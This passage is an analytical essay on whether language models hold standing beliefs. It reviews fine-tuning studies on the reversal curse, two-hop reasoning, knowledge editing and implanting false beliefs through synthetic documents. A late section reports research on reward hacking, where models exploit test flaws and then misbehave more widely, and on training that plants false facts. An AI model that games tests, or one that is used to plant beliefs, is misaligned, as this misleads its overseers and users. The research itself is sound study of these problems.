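Researchers can reduce the problem by reading activations from before the question. Causal tracing does this in effect, since the activations at "Needle" cannot depend on a question that comes later in the sentence. The prompt still has to mention the building, but people also need reminders to bring their standing beliefs to mind, and a reminder is less likely than a question to make someone work out an answer. If a probe could read "Seattle" from the activations at "Needle", that would be good evidence that the network had connected the building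 with the city before processing the question.

Gekhman and colleagues took another approach, using facts that can't be inferred from other facts. If a network can tell an obscure author's husband from other men, and the prompt contains no clue, the information must have been in the weights. The drawback is that philosophers hardly disagree about such cases. Audi and Lycan would both say that someone who has learned the husband's name has a standing belief about it. They disagree about questions such as whether zebras wear overcoats, which a person can answer by inference from what they have stored. A probe would give the same reading in those cases whichever of them was right.

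Between prompts, a network has no activations from which a probe could read a belief. If it believes anything then, the belief must be in its weights, and nobody can yet read a list of propositions directly from weights. But researchers can change the weights to alter one of the model's answers and see which other answers change.

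## Evidence from teaching a model a fact and testing its consequences

The most direct way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of new texts. If the texts describe invented people, researchers know that the facts were not in the model's earlier training data, and they know every sentence about those people that it has been trained on. Reder and Ross had the same advantage when they taught people about James and his train.

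If the model then correctly answers a question that none of the texts answered, it either guessed or derived the answer from what the texts did contain. It may have derived the answer when asked, which points to a disposition to believe. Or training may have already settled the answer in the weights, which is closer to a standing belief. If the model can't answer at all, it probably had neither. This test is much more informative than rewording a question ten times, which hardly changes the odds that a model had stored an answer.

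### Facts that models learn in one direction

The best-known failure comes from GPT-3, a model released in 2020. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned it on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways. For 30 facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. A further group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The largest version of GPT-3 answered new questions with the following accuracy:

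| Order in the training texts | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed a particular film could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training texts, so her name was not a close second to a wrong answer. Yet models such as GPT-4 easily answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the prompt.

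This result is awkward for the idea that a believer tacitly believes whatever follows obviously from what it has stored. Few consequences are more obvious than this one, and many people would say that the two sentences express the same belief. The model had stored the fact, and models can make the inference, but the model did not use the fact when asked about the film. A representationalist could say that the belief is in the weights and that only the director's name retrieves it. Even so, when the question mentions only the film, the result supports neither a standing belief about who directed it nor a disposition to form one.

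GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with facts about real people. When Berglund and colleagues tested it, it could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals.

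Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, since most facts are rare even in a text collection of that size. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a simplified network. In this network, one block of weights links names to descriptions, and another links descriptions to names. Under the paper's assumptions, training in one direction leaves the other block at exactly zero, so the right answer to a reversed question gets no advantage over any wrong one.

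Newer models still fail on reversed questions when researchers train them in the ordinary way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near zero for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025. When they instead hid some words in a passage and trained the model to fill them in, accuracy on the fictitious celebrities rose to 45 per cent. It fell back to zero when they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

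So the successful models had in effect practised the reversed question. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as different as those for unrelated facts. This suggests that the models store the two separately, like the tennis network that stores every comparison, although the analysis could have missed a more complicated connection. These models seem to have a standing belief about who directed the film, but they got it by learning the fact a second time.

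### Two facts and a question that needs both

The reversal experiments require a model to use only one fact, whereas Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two. For example, one training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

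The researchers invented 693 such couples. For 450 of them, the training texts also included the combined question, answered both directly and step by step, to teach the models to combine such facts. For the other 243, the texts gave only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined question for the test. They used four models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

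All four models had learned the separate facts. When they could write out their reasoning, they answered the new questions well, writing, for example, that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in the city of Showing. When they had to reply with the city alone, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right city, and it was about the same as for a city taken from another question.

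This is the clearest example so far of a disposition to believe without a standing belief. The weights held both premises but nothing that favoured Showing as the answer. The model reached it only by writing "Hay" and then using that word to find the city. It is like a person who has to go through the calendar to learn whether two months in a row have 31 days. The result of Dennett's test depends on whether writing one sentence counts as swift.

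Balesni and colleagues tried to help the models answer directly. A network can look up a second fact only after it has found the first, so they trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above. This made no real difference. They suspect that the network represents Hay differently as an answer and as the subject of a question, so the result of one lookup can't be used to start the next.

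Two changes to the experiment did produce direct answers. One was to put both facts in the same training document. The city's name, Showing, then regularly appeared a few words after Russ's, so training may have linked the two without any reasoning about Hay. If so, the model had stored the answer, or at least an association that produces it.

The other approach was to invent only one of the facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones. It directly answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required combining the two, or roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts.

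Nadia does not exist, so no web page could have supplied the answer, and the model must have derived it by combining the two facts. The result does not show whether the model did this during fine-tuning or while answering, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

Larger models answer more two-step questions about real people and things directly, but Balesni and colleagues warn that some of this may be memory.

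### Changing a fact without changing what follows from it

Researchers can also alter a fact that a model already has. Methods that grew out of work by Meng and colleagues do this by directly changing a few selected weights. If someone edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Rome, its answers should also place the tower in Italy and indicate that visitors can pay for tickets in euros.

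In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues built a set of tests for such consequences, which they call ripple effects. They report that the leading editing methods of the time often failed to produce them. The edited model would give the new answer to the question the edit targeted, but old answers to other questions that depended on the edited fact.

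The failures have two possible explanations. The model may have stored "the Space Needle is in the United States" as a separate fact, which the edit didn't change. In that case, it already had a standing belief in that consequence before the edit. Or the edit may have changed only how the model completes one kind of sentence, not its information about the tower's location. The old answers would then still follow from the old location, and the new answer would be little more than a trained phrase.

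The second explanation seems to cover many cases, since later methods had the same weakness. In 2025 researchers tried AlphaEdit, then among the best editing methods, on more complicated claims. They broke each claim into many single-sentence edits, but the model often learned only one aspect of it. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. An edit that leaves the model's answers about most consequences unchanged is poor evidence of a new belief of any kind, though it can show which answers did not depend on the altered weights.

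### A rule that no training text states

Models sometimes learn things from fine-tuning that no single text contains. For example, the texts might give only the distances between well-known cities and a place with a code name. One distance, such as 340 kilometres from London, fits every point on a large circle, but several distances together identify the place as Paris.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on five tasks whose training examples implied some information without stating it. They report that the models could then state this information outright and use it in new kinds of task, without any written reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but later papers report similar results. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to follow a pattern in their choices,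 such as always taking the risky option, could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that said "The code I write is insecure" after training on examples of insecure code.

In some cases the fine-tuned models worked out the hidden information even though putting the same examples in the prompt did not help. This is the reverse of the Daphne Barrington case, where models could draw the conclusion from a prompt but not from training. If a model can't find the answer with all the examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to find it by recalling the same examples from its weights and reasoning about them in a single pass. Most of the inference therefore probably happened during training, before the model was asked the question.

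Training on the distances could lead the network to treat the code name and "Paris" alike without any step that involves drawing a conclusion. Each training step adjusts the weights to predict one distance a little better. The adjustments can all succeed together if the network comes to represent the code name much as it represents Paris.

This is the best evidence that a model can have a standing belief in something nobody told it. It isn't conclusive, because the weights may have stored only the unnamed city's position, from which the model inferred the name "Paris" when asked.

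### Implanting a false belief

Researchers have since taught models much richer claims through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and academic papers, that all take a false claim for granted, and the researchers train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe what they learn this way in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

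For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. They compared this training with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that argued for the claim as persuasively as possible. They measured how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways.

*Distant use* means that the model relies on the claim when nobody mentions it. In the tests, the model wrote software for a smart oven, answered questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

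*Resistance to challenge* is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny. In one test, the model was told that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions.

To measure *resemblance to genuine knowledge*, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then checked whether the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell the false ones from the true ones, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training.

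| Method | Distant use | Resistance to challenge | Resemblance to genuine knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Good, except for absurd claims | Poor | Passes ordinary probes but not the harder test |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, weaker for absurd claims | Good, except for some absurd claims | Passes ordinary probes; only the most plausible claims pass the harder test |

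When challenged, the model trained on documents kept its belief about cakes and argued back. Another model, Qwen3-32B, usually did not abandon such beliefs when it reasoned for longer. Models held absurd claims less firmly. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

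This is strong evidence of a standing belief in the implanted claim. The model could hardly have worked out from its other knowledge that cakes bake at 450°F, since they don't, and nothing in the prompt of a new conversation suggests it, so the information must have come from the weights. This argument is weaker for some of the false claims about recent events, which the original model already found plausible. The persuasive prompt shows why a standing belief requires the information to be in the weights. It produced the same behaviour in everyday tasks, but the model gave up the claim easily and would not have held it without the prompt.

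When a model works out a consequence of the claim, such as an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, it forms that belief as it writes, so its answer shows a disposition to believe the estimate. The implanted belief about temperature still serves as one of its reasons for the estimate, which is one test philosophers have proposed for whether a person already believes something.

The model may not have derived some of the other consequences, because the documents may have stated them. Slocum and colleagues built each set of documents around a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true, including some of the claim's implications. To find out whether a model had derived an answer about bakery safety, someone would first have to search 40,000 documents for that answer. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the account, the model did about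 as well on direct questions but much worse on distant ones. They think variety makes the model connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge, but varied documents are also more likely to contain the answers.

### Passing the tests without a stored belief

A model can do well on several of these measures without having stored the claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. A tag marked "facts" before each document contained the false fact that the document assumed. They then filled the tag with a false fact the model had never trained on and questioned the model as usual.

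The original model acted on such a fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9 per cent of its replies to simple questions. This figure was 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. On most kinds of fact, the model reasoned about consequences and made rough estimates nearly as if the fact had been trained into its weights, and it also invented supporting evidence.

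Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's activations. These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but rarely in the trained model, which processed the fact much like a true one. The trained model's belief was weaker in one respect, since it gave in more readily when users pushed back.

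The model can't have had a standing belief in a fact that first appeared in the prompt. Training instead gave it a disposition to believe whatever the tag contained. So depth, as these tests measure it, depends mostly on how a model treats a claim after acquiring it. A belief can be fairly deep when it is only minutes old, or shallow despite having been in the weights since training.

Measures of belief depth also become less trustworthy once developers train models to score well on them. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The model's scores rose, but the researchers warn that the increase may reflect skill at the test more than belief.

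Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead measured whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A sentence in the training prompt saying that such tricks are acceptable can prevent this wider bad behavior, perhaps because the model then doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat.

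After training on about 56,000 documents with the same message, Llama 3.3 70B approved of reward hacking when asked about it, in related tasks, and in debate. But when it later learned to hack coding tests, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the others scored from 0.25 to 0.36.

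Documents did work when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on texts saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to hack, it reasoned that way about morality much more often. They conclude that the original documents failed because they had to override a link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned from far more text. If so, the model that approved of hacking resembles Schwitzgebel's Ellen, who sincerely states a rule of Spanish grammar that doesn't govern how she speaks. The model had many of the dispositions that go with the belief but lacked an important one. Jose and Stastny tested only one model on one set of tasks. "Hacking is acceptable" is also partly a value judgement, so a plain factual belief might have had more effect on later learning.

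Training of this kind can also make a model credulous. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described AI systems with hidden habits and mentioned invented companies and products. They asked the model whether other things were real. The average probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 per cent to 55 per cent. It also became far worse at telling real things from names the researchers had made up, such as a drug called tavoxidine.

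Tavoxidine appeared in none of the training documents, so the model had no earlier view of it. Its answers are like those of the people in Cincinnati who had opinions on the Public Affairs Act. They show a disposition to believe that is unrelated to the claims in the documents. This is a problem for any experiment that counts agreement with untaught consequences. If a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F also agrees that bakeries need thicker oven gloves, it may have derived this from the baking temperature, or it may now agree with more claims in general. Researchers can check by including claims that do not follow from the taught one. Nutter and colleagues found almost no increase in general agreement when they trained a model on the documents before training it as an assistant.

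### Worked out in training, or when someone asks?

Researchers who fine-tune a model on a fact know what the training texts contained, but not what the model learned from them. The model might derive a consequence of the fact during training and store it. If it later recalled that consequence to answer a question, researchers might wrongly conclude that it had worked out the answer when asked, because no text had stated it.

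The failures show that training on a fact doesn't automatically store its obvious consequences. If it did, a model taught that Daphne Barrington directed a film could name her when asked who directed it. Training on one sentence determines the answer to another question only if that answer depends on the same weights. Whether it does can depend on the network's design. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) compares two simplified networks that learned their training data equally well. Only the one that represented a weight matrix as the product of two other matrices gave the right answers about untaught implications.

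The question about Nadia is a good place to test the objection, because Llama sometimes answered it directly. During fine-tuning, the name "Scala" may have activated what the network knew about Odersky, so that Nadia became linked to him as well. Or the network may have gone from Nadia to Scala to Odersky only when asked. An experiment could tell these apart by changing the second fact afterwards:

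1. Teach a model the favourite programming languages of many invented people. Keep the people for whom it can directly name the language's creator.
2. Train it further on texts saying that someone else created each language, for example that Ilse Brandt created Scala. These texts must never mention Nadia or the other invented people.
3. Ask again, without written reasoning, who created Nadia's favourite language.

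If the model works out the answer when asked, it should now say Brandt. If it had stored a link between Nadia and Odersky, it should still say Odersky, since nothing in the new texts should change what it stored about Nadia.

Some old answers would survive or disappear for other reasons, so the experiment needs two comparisons. For a separate group of invented people, the texts in the first step should state the creator outright. This shows how often a stored answer survives the second round of training. The researchers should also ask who created Scala, to see how often the old answer survives even there. With invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of the stored answers survive and that 5 per cent of answers about the languages themselves do. If 22 per cent of the answers about people like Nadia stay the same, and *s* is the share that the model had stored, then

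0.90*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.22,

which gives *s* = 0.2. The model would have stored about a fifth of these answers and worked out the rest when asked.

Finding "Odersky" in the activations at Nadia's name, before the prompt has mentioned a creator, would prove little, because the network could have computed it on reading the name. Not finding it there would prove little either, since networks can retrieve a fact from fine-tuning at the very end of the prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes running a network with its fine-tuned weights at some tokens of a prompt and its original weights at the others. Recovering nearly all of what the model had learned required the fine-tuned weights at both the first name in the sentence and the last token.

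The retraining experiment would work less well for the city with the code name. Suppose the researchers retrained the model to change its information about Paris, and its answers about the code-named city changed too. Those answers would count as computed in the experiment, because they depend on something else in the weights. But if both names lead to the same place on an internal map, someone who thinks of beliefs as maps would say that the model already believed those answers, and that the retraining changed its beliefs about Paris and the code-named city together.
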